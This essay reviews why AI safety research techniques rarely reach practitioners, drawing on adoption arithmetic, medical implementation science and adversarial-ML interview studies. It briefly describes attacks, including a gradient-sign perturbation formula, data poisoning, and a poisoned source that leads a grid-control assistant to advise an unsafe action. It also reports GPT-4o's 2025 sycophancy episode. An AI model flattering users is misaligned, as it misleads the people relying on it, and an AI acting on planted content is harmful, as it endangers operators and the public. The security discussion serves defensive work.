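# From AI safety research to everyday practice: why useful techniques go unused and what guides can do about it

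## AI safety research and the people meant to use it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether through malfunction, misuse or attack. Much of this work produces techniques, which are specific methods for making a system safer or more secure, such as an output filter (a program that checks a model's answer before the user sees it) or a procedure for testing a model before release. The people who would have to apply these techniques are practitioners, who build, buy, deploy, secure or oversee AI systems as part of their job. Adoption means that practitioners use a technique regularly in real work, not just that they know of it or have written it into a policy that nobody follows.

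Much AI safety research never reaches the people meant to use it. In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) warn that useful contributions can "easily be lost in the sea of collective AI efforts". They collected more than 1,200 papers, reports and other resources for the guide before stopping in late 2025.

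### Who does the research and who needs it

AI safety researchers work in universities, companies and civil-society organisations. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They are both researchers and practitioners, since they employ safety researchers and have their own systems to protect. A downstream developer builds a product on a model that another organisation trained, such as a small firm that sells insurers an assistant for handling claims. The insurers who buy the assistant are also practitioners, and they may have no staff who have read a machine-learning paper.

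What people can do with a safety technique depends on their role. A new training method is mostly relevant to frontier developers. A small firm that only has access to a model over the internet cannot retrain it, but can put a filter around it. An insurer can do neither, but it can ask for the filter in the contract and check afterwards that it is running.

People share techniques through documents and some code, and different kinds of these leave different amounts of work to the reader. The output filter is a convenient technique to use as an example.

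| Kind of document | Usual writers | What a reader would get from it about output filters |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Academic and company researchers | How one filter works, and how much it caught in one set of experiments |
| Software tool | Researchers, companies, volunteers | A filter that runs, perhaps with little explanation |
| Principle | Governments, international bodies, companies | The aim that AI systems should not produce harmful content |
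| Standard | Standards-setting organisations | A requirement to control harmful output, worded so that somebody can check it |
| Synthesis report | Think tanks, academics | What many studies or guidance documents, taken together, recommend about output controls |
| Guide | Government agencies, industry groups, think tanks | Which team should install the filter, at what stage, and where to find instructions |

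Crichton and colleagues find many principles and many detailed papers, but little that connects the two. They say a few organisations have started to fill this gap, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which wrote a playbook to accompany its framework for managing AI risk, but that each effort covers only part of what is needed.

### Lost, rightly ignored, or there under another name

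A lost technique is one that works in a given setting, that the organisation there needs and can afford, and that nobody there uses. Because the definition depends on the setting, a filter that counts as lost at one company may be useless at another.

Ignoring a technique is often the right decision. A filter that did well on English test questions may fail on customers' messages in Portuguese. Filters also slow down answers and block some harmless ones. A tool that sorts invoices has little need for a defence against requests for weapon designs, and a firm of twelve people can't run a test that takes a team of specialists three months. *The paths from research to improved health outcomes* (Glasziou and Haynes, 2005) recounts how the US Institute of Medicine sorted failures of care into overuse, underuse and misuse. Failing to adopt a technique that would help is a form of underuse, but a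 campaign that treated every unused technique as a loss would push organisations into overuse.

Some organisations already use a safety technique under another name. A bank, for example, may have a "response validation layer" that does exactly what an output filter does. Crichton and colleagues point out that AI models are at their core software systems, and that many of their own recommendations build on processes organisations already use to manage software. So organisations probably do a fair amount of AI safety work under names that their security and quality teams chose years ago. A survey that uses only the researchers' terms would count these organisations as non-users.

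In any real case, it is hard to tell whether an unused technique was lost or rightly ignored. Calling it lost requires knowing that it would have worked in that organisation, and the published evidence may not show whether it would have.

### Five steps, and what happens when they multiply

Between the paper and routine use, people in the organisation have to do five things:

1. find the technique, or a tool or guide that contains it;
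2. judge it sound, and suited to their own system;
3. translate it into steps that a manager can assign to a team and check;
4. authorise the work and supply the people, money and time;
5. keep the technique up to date as models, attacks and products change.

Practitioners can drop a technique at any of these points, and the result looks the same from outside. For example, a company may have no output filter because nobody there has heard of them or because the finance director refused to pay for one.

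Simple arithmetic shows how the losses add up. Start with all the techniques that work in the setting, meet a need there and cost no more than the organisation can pay, so that whatever falls out along the way is a real loss. Let p₁ be the share of these that the organisation finds, p₂ the share of the found ones that it judges sound, and so on. Each rate is conditional: it counts only the techniques that got through the step before. Then

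share of techniques in use = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If the organisation starts with 1,000 such techniques and 60% pass each stage, it finds 600, judges 360 of them sound, translates 216 into steps, authorises about 130 and keeps about 78 (7.8%) going. All the rates in this example are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic. Although most techniques pass each stage, more than nine in ten are lost by the end.

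Suppose one step improves from 60% to 90%. The share in use rises from 7.8% to 11.7%, whichever step it is, because all five start at the same rate. Even a perfect step raises the share only to 13%, because the other four still have a combined rate of 0.6⁴. Raising all five steps to 90% gives 59%.

Even a very effective remedy for one step can therefore leave overall use low. An excellent search engine for safety papers doesn't help an organisation that has no one to implement the techniques it finds. A guide that turns advice into clear tasks doesn't help either if nobody has the authority to assign them.

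When the rates are unequal, effort is best spent on the weakest step. With four steps at 90% and one at 20%, the share in use is about 13%. Doubling the weak rate to 40% doubles the share to 26%, whereas raising one of the 90% steps to 100% brings it only to about 15%. So it is worth finding out where an organisation loses techniques before offering it anything. The weakest step may well differ between a frontier developer and an insurer.

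Remedies also work better together. In the example with five equal steps, raising one step from 60% to 90% adds 3.9 percentage points, but raising two adds 9.7, more than twice as much. Someone who tests each remedy alone will see two small effects and may give up on both.

The formula is valid because it only multiplies conditional probabilities, but it is doubtful that the other rates stay the same when one of them changes. For example, if a security team has time to install ten new techniques a year, a catalogue that doubles the number it finds will halve the rate at the fourth step. The team will still install ten, though they may be better chosen. Real organisations also take the steps out of order, as when a manager approves a purchase before anyone has looked at the evidence. The formula also counts all techniques equally, though a single good access control might prevent more harm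 than a dozen minor filters.

### Seventeen years

People in medicine have long worried that research is lost before anyone uses it. In *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000), Balas and Boren calculated that new evidence takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice, a figure that has since become famous.

For nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and eye examinations for people with diabetes, they divided the current rate of use by the number of years since the landmark trial. The average was 3.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, a procedure takes 15.6 years to go from zero to 50% use. They subtracted the 6.3 years, at minimum, that evidence takes to get into reviews and textbooks, which left 9.3 years to get from textbook to practice. Adding other researchers' figures for the earlier stages brought the total to 17 years.

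Balas and Boren chose the 50% endpoint themselves and asked whether it should count as success. The average also covers very different cases. Mammography, supported by a 1982 trial, had reached 70%, while clot-dissolving treatment, supported by a 1971 trial, stood at 20%. A year later, the Institute of Medicine's *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001) still repeated the figure as "about 15 to 20 years", citing Balas and Boren.

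In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) found 23 papers on delays in health research, few of them comparable. Three gave a figure of 17 years, but each timed something different. Balas and Boren timed the path from original research to use. Another team traced papers on the care of newborn babies back through four generations of citations and found delays of 13 to 21 years, depending on the treatment. The third timed drugs from discovery to sale, and 17 years was the top of its range. Only one of the 23 papers measured the delay up to use in practice. Morris and colleagues suspect the estimates may agree because citation indexes and people's memories go back only so far, which limits how long a delay researchers can measure.

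Even the best-known of the three estimates, Balas and Boren's 17 years, is uncertain. One of the studies they added together gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and Morris and colleagues calculate that accounting for this range raises the total to as much as 23 years.

*From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* reports that the idea of a 17-year average became considerably more popular after Morris and colleagues published the review that questioned it. The number spread much further than the doubts about it, which is a caution for anyone who condenses research for busy readers.

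Delay reduces the return on research. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate for British research on heart disease, in which the yearly return from better health was 13% if results took 10 years to reach patients and 6% if they took 25. But they also insist that some delay is necessary, because it takes time to establish that a treatment is safe and effective. Their review also describes the opposite failure, in which doctors gave heart-attack patients the drug lidocaine as a precaution for 25 years with no evidence that it worked.

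It also reports that a paper introducing a new statistical method to medicine needed four to six years to collect 25 citations, while an article explaining a method could collect 500 in the same time. Citations don't measure use directly, but a twentyfold difference is large.

None of this gives a figure for the delay in AI, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates only from 2017. An average delay also covers only the techniques that are eventually adopted. In *An introduction to implementation science for the non-specialist*, Bauer, Damschroder and colleagues (2015) repeat the 17-year average but call it too optimistic, because only about half of proven practices ever reach widespread use.

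### A science of getting things used

Concern about this gap gave rise to implementation science, the study of how proven methods come into routine use. Chambers and Emmons (2024), in *Navigating the field of implementation science towards maturity*, trace its recent growth to several sources, including the evidence-based medicine movement of the 1990s. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a health system for former soldiers, started one of the oldest programmes in 1998. By 2005 the US National Institutes of Health had an agency-wide effort, and between 2007 and 2014 it funded 146 studies under its calls for this kind of research. Political scientists had begun studying how governments carry out policies earlier, in the 1970s, and tried for thirty years without success to build a grand theory of implementation. *The Cultural Politics of ‘Implementation Science’* notes that the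 healthcare literature seldom refers to their work.

Bauer and colleagues draw two distinctions that also apply to AI. The first is between clinical studies, which measure what a treatment does for patients, and implementation studies, which usually measure how often and how well clinicians use it. A technique can work and still be used rarely or badly. The second is between dissemination, which spreads information with at most some teaching, and implementation, which addresses the obstacles in a particular place, for example by training staff, showing clinicians figures on their own performance, or sending a coach to help a team change its routine. By that standard, an organisation that only posts a guide on its website is disseminating it, however practical the guide is.

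The veterans' programme began with conventional research on health services, then described which practices went unused and why, and only later tested ways to change this. Chambers and Emmons cite critics who think the field as a whole is still too cautious, favouring interventions that are relatively easy to introduce and sites that already have the resources. Its researchers also tend to measure success by publications and grants, which are poor measures of whether patients benefit. Getting people to stop doing what does not work has received little attention. A review of two US agencies found 20 grants for it in 17 years.

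Crichton and colleagues took the basic questions of their guide (what, when, where, who, how and why) partly from this literature. They add that the literature describes many approaches for turning a recommendation into practice, but no single process that everyone accepts.

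## Where research questions and deployment needs differ

The five steps from paper to routine use start with a technique that works and that somebody needs. Whether a study can produce such a technique depends heavily on the question the researchers choose.

Take the output filter again. A researcher who wants to know whether a new filter beats older ones may test it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, which makes for a clean comparison. Suppose it catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. On 1,000 answers of each kind it blocks 950 harmful and 10 harmless, so 99% of its blocks are correct. A company with a chatbot wants to know what the filter would do to its own traffic. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, then out of a million answers the filter catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of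 its blocks are now correct. If b is the share of answers that are harmful, t the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless answers it blocks by mistake, then

share of blocks that are correct = t·b / (t·b + f·(1 − b))

The figures are hypothetical, but the formula applies to any filter. A company can do this calculation if the paper reports t and f separately and both rates hold for its own customers. A single score from a balanced test is of very little use to it.

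Researchers also decide which model to test, what an attacker knows about it, and whether to include human participants. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes how this last choice played out in explainable AI, the field that tries to show how a model reached its answer. Researchers designed their methods assuming that people would work better with a model if they could see its reasons. Later experiments with human participants found that explanations can lead people to rely on the model too much and make worse decisions.

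### Counting papers about systems in use

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much published work deals with AI after release. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities.

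They first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "risk" and "testing", which removed about half the papers. A language model then checked the rest, kept 1,178 as research on safety and reliability, and put each of those into one of eight categories. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided credit in proportion to the number of authors from each. This gives 1,527 company papers, including 255 on safety, and 3,578 university papers, including 438 on safety.

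The companies' safety papers concentrate on testing and alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for keywords from areas they consider high-risk, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. They found 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%). Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering practices, so someone running an output filter would find almost nothing from these eleven institutions about how such filters perform in use.

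The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The team's own summary, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025), misstates the figure when it claims that 96% of the companies' "safety" output stops before deployment. Among the safety papers alone, the share in high-risk areas would be roughly 12%. This estimate uses the paper's figures for how much of each area is safety research, and assumes that they apply equally to companies and universities.

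A keyword match also doesn't show that a paper is about a deployed system. A laboratory test of hallucinations (facts a model invents) counts towards the 4%, while a study of a tutoring app's live conversations might not match any of the keywords. The medical search terms covered hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so a paper that mentions only patients would be missed. In a footnote, Strauss and colleagues report that they had two language models sort the testing papers separately. By this count, 15–35% of the papers dealt substantively with systems after release, with little difference between companies and universities, but both models left many papers unclassified.

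The study is also hard to repeat because the paper identifies the classifying model as o3-mini in one place, GPT-4o-mini in another and o4-mini in a third. The definition of alignment has "pre-deployment" in its title, so every alignment paper counts as pre-deployment whatever it contains. The study excludes system cards, the reports in which companies publish some of their safety findings when they release a new model.

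Even a perfect count would be a poor measure of usefulness. When a frontier developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, every developer who builds on that model benefits without reading the research behind it. This is a good reason for companies to do much of their work before release. The count still supports a narrower worry about practitioners who must filter, monitor or repair a system that somebody else trained.

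Strauss and colleagues also claim that companies increasingly keep findings to themselves. They cite press reporting that Google DeepMind may be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons. Their own data show fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have no chatbot products to protect. The drop could have several causes, so it isn't by itself evidence of secrecy. Their argument from incentives is stronger. Companies hold the logs of what their systems do, and a published finding of bias or manipulation could help someone sue them.

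In spring 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and users complained that it had become sycophantic, agreeing with whatever they said. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. In its account of the episode, which the AI Disclosures Project quotes, the company said that it had research under way on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that this work had not become part of its deployment process. Researchers at Anthropic had published a paper on sycophancy in 2023, so relevant research existed both publicly and inside OpenAI, but it didn't inform the decision to release the update.

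### Security research and real attackers

Security makes a good test case because researchers have been interviewing practitioners about it for years. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and of defences against them. An attacker may poison the training data, copy a model by questioning it many times, or alter an input so that the model misreads it. Many papers on altered inputs use the model's gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for each part of the input, how fast the model's error would rise if that part increased. For a picture x and an error L, a simple version of the attack is

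x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

where ∇ₓL is the gradient and ε is a step too small for a person to notice. Each pixel moves slightly in whichever direction makes the error larger. The calculation is quick, but it needs the model's internal numbers, which researchers call white-box access.

Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, reported that researchers had published more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years, but few organisations were using them. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, most of them in sensitive fields such as finance, health care and government. Only five organisations had a working knowledge of the subject. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools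 to secure their models (the paper's introduction says 25 of 28). Six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One analyst, whose main worries were phishing and malware, said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt the organisation most. Ten chose poisoned data, six chose a stolen model, and two chose altered inputs, the kind of attack that gradients are used to create. Nobody chose altered objects in the physical world, perhaps because none of these organisations made cars or drones.

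These interviews don't show that the research was irrelevant, because the 22 organisations without tools were looking for guidance. Many security analysts also assumed that popular machine-learning libraries were already hardened against attack, so they had no reason to look for a defence. Siva Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, concluded that practitioners needed machine-learning versions of the resources they already had for ordinary software, such as a searchable catalogue of attacks, severity scores and incident response plans. Developing each of these is also a research problem, though a less glamorous one than devising a new attack.

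Three years later, in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people who built machine-learning systems in companies, recruiting them through a freelancing website. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before release, and none reported monitoring for attacks afterwards. The reading available to them on the subject was mostly research papers, and they lacked defences ready for production. Several forecast sales, property values or deliveries, often from a company's own records. An outsider would have trouble getting an altered input into such a system, so some of these people may have been right to do without a defence.

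The best-known criticism of the field's assumptions is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). It came out of a July 2022 research seminar in Germany that opened with a talk on what practitioners think about machine-learning security. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not made the published defences a priority. A spammer, for example, can get past a filter by misspelling a word, without computing any gradients. They want researchers to describe threats precisely and measure what an attack costs, and call for more collaboration between universities and industry.

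Other papers have reached similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a public list kept by the research organisation MITRE. It notes that academics had carried out some of them without malice, and that it was unclear who would want to do the same in earnest. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues along the same lines about systems that watch a computer network for intruders. An outsider can't see such a model's gradients or query it, and can't freely alter one of the features it measures because the features constrain one another. The paper still calls gradient attacks a powerful research tool, which seems fair because a developer has full access to its own model and can use them to look for weaknesses.

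A weakness of the argument is that people who don't look for attacks won't find any, and none of the practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed was monitoring for them. Mink and colleagues also list attacks that did happen. Attackers poisoned the malware detector of the scanning service VirusTotal, and others fooled the face recognition of the Chinese payments company Ant Group to impersonate its customers.

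How much access attackers have also depends on the system. An attack built on one model can work on another, and someone who can query a model often enough may be able to build a substitute and compute gradients on it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, including its internal numbers. The objection to white-box research is therefore strong for an intrusion detector inside a company network and much weaker for a public chatbot.

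Another complaint is that researchers test models in isolation. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, drew on their experience evaluating a widely deployed product and found that the great majority of papers study standalone models. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, point out that models in practice are parts of larger systems. A bank's fraud model, for instance, may work alongside a login, a spending limit and a clerk who checks unusual payments. The spending limit may stop an attack that fools the model, and an attacker could also target the clerk instead.

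As recently as February 2026, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* cited the 2020 interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues as the inspiration for its own study of industry professionals.

### Systems that cannot stop

The most detailed recent account of the mismatch concerns critical infrastructure, such as electricity, water and hospitals. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, analysed 226 papers, government reports and industry documents in *SoK* (2026). They find that researchers typically assume that experiments can be repeated offline, that systems have clear boundaries and that models can be inspected. But infrastructure operators run old equipment around the clock, have few chances to test anything, and depend on suppliers who reveal little.

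Thapa and colleagues' main example is an electricity company that buys an AI assistant to help its control room sort incidents and plan maintenance. The assistant consults manuals, tickets and suppliers' notices. An attacker tampers with one of these sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. Thapa and colleagues identify five gaps between research and practice, and each could plausibly appear in this control room.

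**Tempo.** Attackers can use AI to work faster, while defenders still need people to validate and approve what they do. Researchers usually report how accurate or how fast a detector is. Thapa and colleagues would rather measure the whole time from the start of the unsafe behaviour until somebody has contained it:

time to containment = detection + checking the alert + interpreting it + escalation + approval + action + confirmation

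Suppose that detection takes one minute and everything else takes 40. A detector ten times as fast might lead to an excellent paper, but it would save only 54 seconds out of 41 minutes, or about 2%. An alert that shows the operator exactly what to disconnect could save far more.

Published methods for finding poisoned data usually require access to the training data. The electricity company can't see what the supplier trained the assistant on, and may not be told when the supplier changes the model.

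Researchers tend to test one bounded system, but in the control room, the wrong switching action puts stress on neighbouring networks, and other software picks up the same false information. Only 23 of the 226 sources covered how failures spread between systems, and Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on this sparse.

The oversight procedure requires a person to approve every recommendation. In the emergency, a tired operator with dozens of alarms and incomplete information approves this one because it looks like normal procedure. An experiment that records only whether a human was present would count the oversight as a working safeguard.

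**Capacity.** Researchers often assume that the team using a prototype will have the right skills, tools and procedures. The electricity company's security staff may never have handled an AI incident. If one happens at three in the morning, they may have no instructions for taking the assistant out of service while the control room keeps working.

Thapa and colleagues treat unclear accountability separately, as one of four reasons sound research fails to become a working safeguard. An operator has to follow several sets of rules, on cybersecurity, safety, privacy and purchasing, which use different terms and divide responsibility differently. Suppose the assistant starts to misbehave after an update. The control room thinks the IT department approved the update, the IT department thinks the contract left this to the supplier, and nobody is sure who may restore the old version. The other three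 reasons are principles that nobody has turned into procedures, prototypes that don't work with old equipment, and experiments that leave out the operators' constraints.

Thapa and colleagues base all this on a literature review, which they say doesn't measure how common any problem is. They began with five dimensions of risk and ended with one gap for each, so the number of gaps probably reflects their method more than conditions in control rooms. They acknowledge that predefined categories can bias a review in this way. The individual gaps are still plausible, and an operator could check most of them against its own last incident.

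### Benchmarks without news of their users

Benchmarks should be among the easiest research products to use. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, such as a collection of requests for hateful text and a count of how often the model complies. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of such benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry at the time and one at a university, and they worked on topics including mental health, bias and toxic language.

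The developers wanted people to use their benchmarks to measure progress, compare models and hold companies to account, but they were often unsure whether anybody did. One had put his benchmark on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but didn't know whether other developers had adopted it. Those in industry relied on internal tests, not published benchmarks, for their own safety decisions. These tests drew on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).

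Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumes that companies will soon train their models on any question he publishes, so he estimates an expiry date for each dataset. The other four had made no changes since publication and planned none. They mentioned the time and resources that updates would take, and one had dropped his plans to improve his benchmark because he never learned whether anyone was using it. Neglect can lead to further neglect, because a benchmark that isn't maintained loses its value and then attracts even fewer users who might report a problem.

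The developers also struggled to get people to agree on what counts as harm. One described repeated training sessions and several rounds of labelling with clinical experts, who still found it hard to reach consensus. Li and colleagues cite a review of 210 safety benchmarks in which 94% disclosed uncertainty about their labels. A common remedy is to require a minimum level of agreement and drop the borderline cases. This gives cleaner scores, but the dropped cases are probably the ones a company's moderators need most help with.

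The interviews covered five people, mostly from the interviewers' own professional network, so they can't show how common any of this is, only that it happens to people who know the field from inside. Li and colleagues propose that a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collect reports from users and pass them back, and that companies publish outlines of how they test internally.

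### Why researchers ask these questions

Researchers need results that others will accept as new. In slides on attacks that matter, Carlini (2021) wrote, "I don't care if a defense is robust." He wants to learn something new. That is a reasonable aim for science, but a paper can achieve it without giving practitioners anything to install. Testing last year's filter on a hospital's messages may be more useful to the hospital than a new result, but it is harder to present as a discovery.

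Researchers also need something to measure. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, most of them at universities. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric". Technical researchers tended to value studies with human participants less than researchers in other disciplines did. Respondents said the main obstacles to such studies were a lack of time, money and access to participants. Running a benchmark requires no participants and produces a number that fits in a table. People who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in human studies, so their complaints may be stronger than average.

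Strauss and colleagues report that independent researchers lack access to companies' data on how AI is used, and have to work with press reports of incidents and a few old or heavily summarised collections of conversations. They propose access in tiers. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would get more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators would have legal powers to demand the rest. Companies and researchers would both need protection from lawsuits. The software for recording such data already exists, so the main obstacle is that companies have little to gain from sharing it.

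Strauss and colleagues also blame a preoccupation with existential risk, the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. They think this preoccupation makes researchers look for danger inside the model and neglect the product around it. Their counts of papers cannot test this claim. People concerned about existential risk could reply that some harms would be so severe that studying them after release would be too late.

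That answer is one form of a broader argument that research should run ahead of present demand. Practitioners ask for help with recent incidents, but a defence may take years to develop. Thapa and colleagues describe how AI tools lower the expertise needed for several stages of an attack, so a method that was too laborious for criminals in 2020 may become practical. If researchers had worked only on what organisations considered urgent in 2020, they would have spent more time on phishing and less on model security.

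Researchers can reasonably study attacks that nobody has tried yet, but they shouldn't rely on assumptions that will never hold, such as an attacker being able to read the gradients of a detector inside a company network. They also have to say whose system they have in mind and what would have to change for the threat to become real.

A research question can also be both novel and useful. Carlini asked his colleagues to look for assumptions that are true in practice but that few people have studied. His examples include malware detection, where the attacker can hardly query the detector and doesn't know which features of a file it examines or what kind of model it uses. Limits on how much each input value may change, which are standard in papers about images, don't matter there. A researcher who accepted these conditions would have a new problem to publish on, and the results would describe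 a detector that people use.

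## Why practitioners miss techniques that have been published

Suppose a small online shop runs a support chatbot on a model it rents from a frontier AI company. A customer asks about a late parcel and gets a stranger's home address. The shop's only developer has an afternoon to find out how to stop this happening again. Researchers have published methods that would help her, but whether she finds them depends on what she searches for and how she interprets the results.

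### One leak, several literatures

"AI safety" would be a poor search term. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked developers what they understood by it. One talked about offensive answers and local laws, another about stolen data, racist output and bugs in generated code, and a third about privacy and invented facts. The interviewers steered people back when they brought up carbon emissions or superintelligent machines. The current version of the paper uses "AI failure" in its research questions because that was closer to what the developers had in mind.

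"Chatbot leaking customer data" is better, but the leak could have more than one cause. The shop may have fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on old support conversations, and the model may now be reproducing one of them, which researchers call memorisation. Or the chatbot may look up orders in a database without checking who is asking. Security specialists call this broken access control, and they were writing about it long before chatbots existed. She should also worry about customers who trick the chatbot into revealing addresses, for which the search terms are "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection".

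The remedies differ too. Masking names and addresses before fine-tuning helps against memorisation but does nothing about the database. A more mathematical defence against memorisation is differential privacy. A training procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's records, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

In differential privacy, the number ε is called the "privacy budget". At ε = 0.1, one person's records can make any result at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 5, they can make a result up to about 148 times as likely, which is a weak guarantee. One developer interviewed by Gao and colleagues doubted that most users know what a privacy budget is. People who have never heard the term can't search for it, and those who find it still have to work out which ε suits their data, such as a shop's address book.

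Governance documents have the same problem with terminology. Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) observe in *The Unified Control Framework* that AI laws in different jurisdictions address similar concerns in different terms, and that the rapid growth of competing approaches and vocabularies has made governance needlessly complex. They work for Credo AI, an AI governance vendor, so they have an interest in making this complaint, but readers can easily check it by comparing any two of the documents.

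### What the search brings back

Even developers who know the right search terms have to find the useful pages among the rest. Crichton and colleagues say that poor search results, blog posts and, increasingly, AI-generated articles crowd out good guidance.

Research on computer security advice gives a rough idea of how much material a practitioner may have to sort through to find something usable. *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (Redmiles, Warford and colleagues, 2020) drew on 1,896 documents. These came from the top 20 Google results for each of 110 digital security queries, written by 50 people, and from websites that security researchers, IT staff and librarians recommended. Paid reviewers judged 1,264 of the documents to be mainly about online security, privacy or safety. Of those, 229 were advertisements and 421 contained no advice that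 a reader could act on, which left 614, or about a third of all the documents. The researchers collected the pages in September 2017, before AI-generated text was common on the web, and studied advice for home users. The usable share may be higher or lower for a developer looking for a way to stop memorisation.

The useful documents are also scattered. The 1,200 resources that Crichton and colleagues collected came from academic papers, industry reports and "grey literature" (documents that organisations publish outside journals and publishing houses). Reading them all at half an hour each would take 600 hours, or 15 working weeks.

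She also has little guidance on which sources to trust. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers follow new techniques on sites such as Reddit and Twitter, but warn that blindly adopting what they find there could backfire. Half of their interviewees relied on the reputation of the company that supplied a model, dataset or service. One noted that many people choose Meta's models and don't feel they need to think much about the ethical side. Reputation is an easy and reasonable test of the supplier's model, but it doesn't show whether the shop's own database checks who is requesting data.

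### What downstream developers worry about and do

Gao and colleagues looked for people in roughly this developer's position. They contacted 667 Hugging Face users, 13 of whom came to an interview, and added five developers from their own network. Two of the 18 gave no useful answers, which left 16 interviews of about an hour each. The researchers then wrote a questionnaire based on themes from the interviews and gave it to people on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take surveys. They removed respondents who lacked relevant experience, described their projects unconvincingly or failed an attention check, and kept 86.

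Interviews and surveys show only what developers have in mind, so in January 2025 the team also downloaded all 874 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. Two researchers sorted the incidents by the concerns the interviewees had raised, and could assign an incident to more than one concern.

| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance in the survey (of 5) | Share of incidents |
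|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Unreliable model | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Data leaking from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Content of the fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |

Data leaks scored near the top for importance but hardly appear among the incidents. Gao and colleagues point out that the database records what users and journalists can see, and a leak may go unnoticed outside the company, so the low count doesn't show that leaks are rare. They also conclude that developers pay too little attention to misuse, because irresponsible use got the lowest importance score but accounts for nearly a third of incidents. The interviews support this conclusion better than the survey does, since irresponsible use still scored 4.21 out of 5 for importance.

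Fourteen of the 16 tested their models for failures, though some just tried a few questions picked at random. Only five mentioned reading up on a model's risks before building on it. Seven filtered what went into or came out of the model. One used Llama Guard, a ready-made filter model, and another removed private details from answers with regular expressions, patterns for recognising text such as phone numbers. A developer working for a bank masked customers' details before training, and another kept the databases on the company's own premises. Together, the 16 had found several of the remedies that the shop needs, but a newcomer would have to interview them to get the list. The survey can't show how common filters are, because it covered only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned.

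In the survey, 86% of respondents agreed that gaps in their knowledge of terms and techniques were an obstacle. Poor documentation of models and datasets tied with a shortage of staff for the highest score. Respondents also had trouble interpreting policies (79%). One interviewee described a rule against any "untrusted third-party library" that didn't clearly define "untrusted", so developers sometimes had to decide for themselves.

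The 86% agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are shown. Only three interviewees had brought up the knowledge gap, and even the obstacle with the least agreement, the trade-off between a model's performance and its safety, got 64%. The survey supports the view that developers feel they lack knowledge, but it can't be used to rank this obstacle against the others, most of which scored within a few tenths of a point of one another.

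### Would existing research have prevented the failures?

Gao and colleagues argue that some of the failures in the database "could have been prevented if relevant research were applied". Their one supporting example is companies that dismissed employees solely on the decision of an AI system. They say that following ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, would have avoided or at least mitigated the harm, because the standard requires human involvement.

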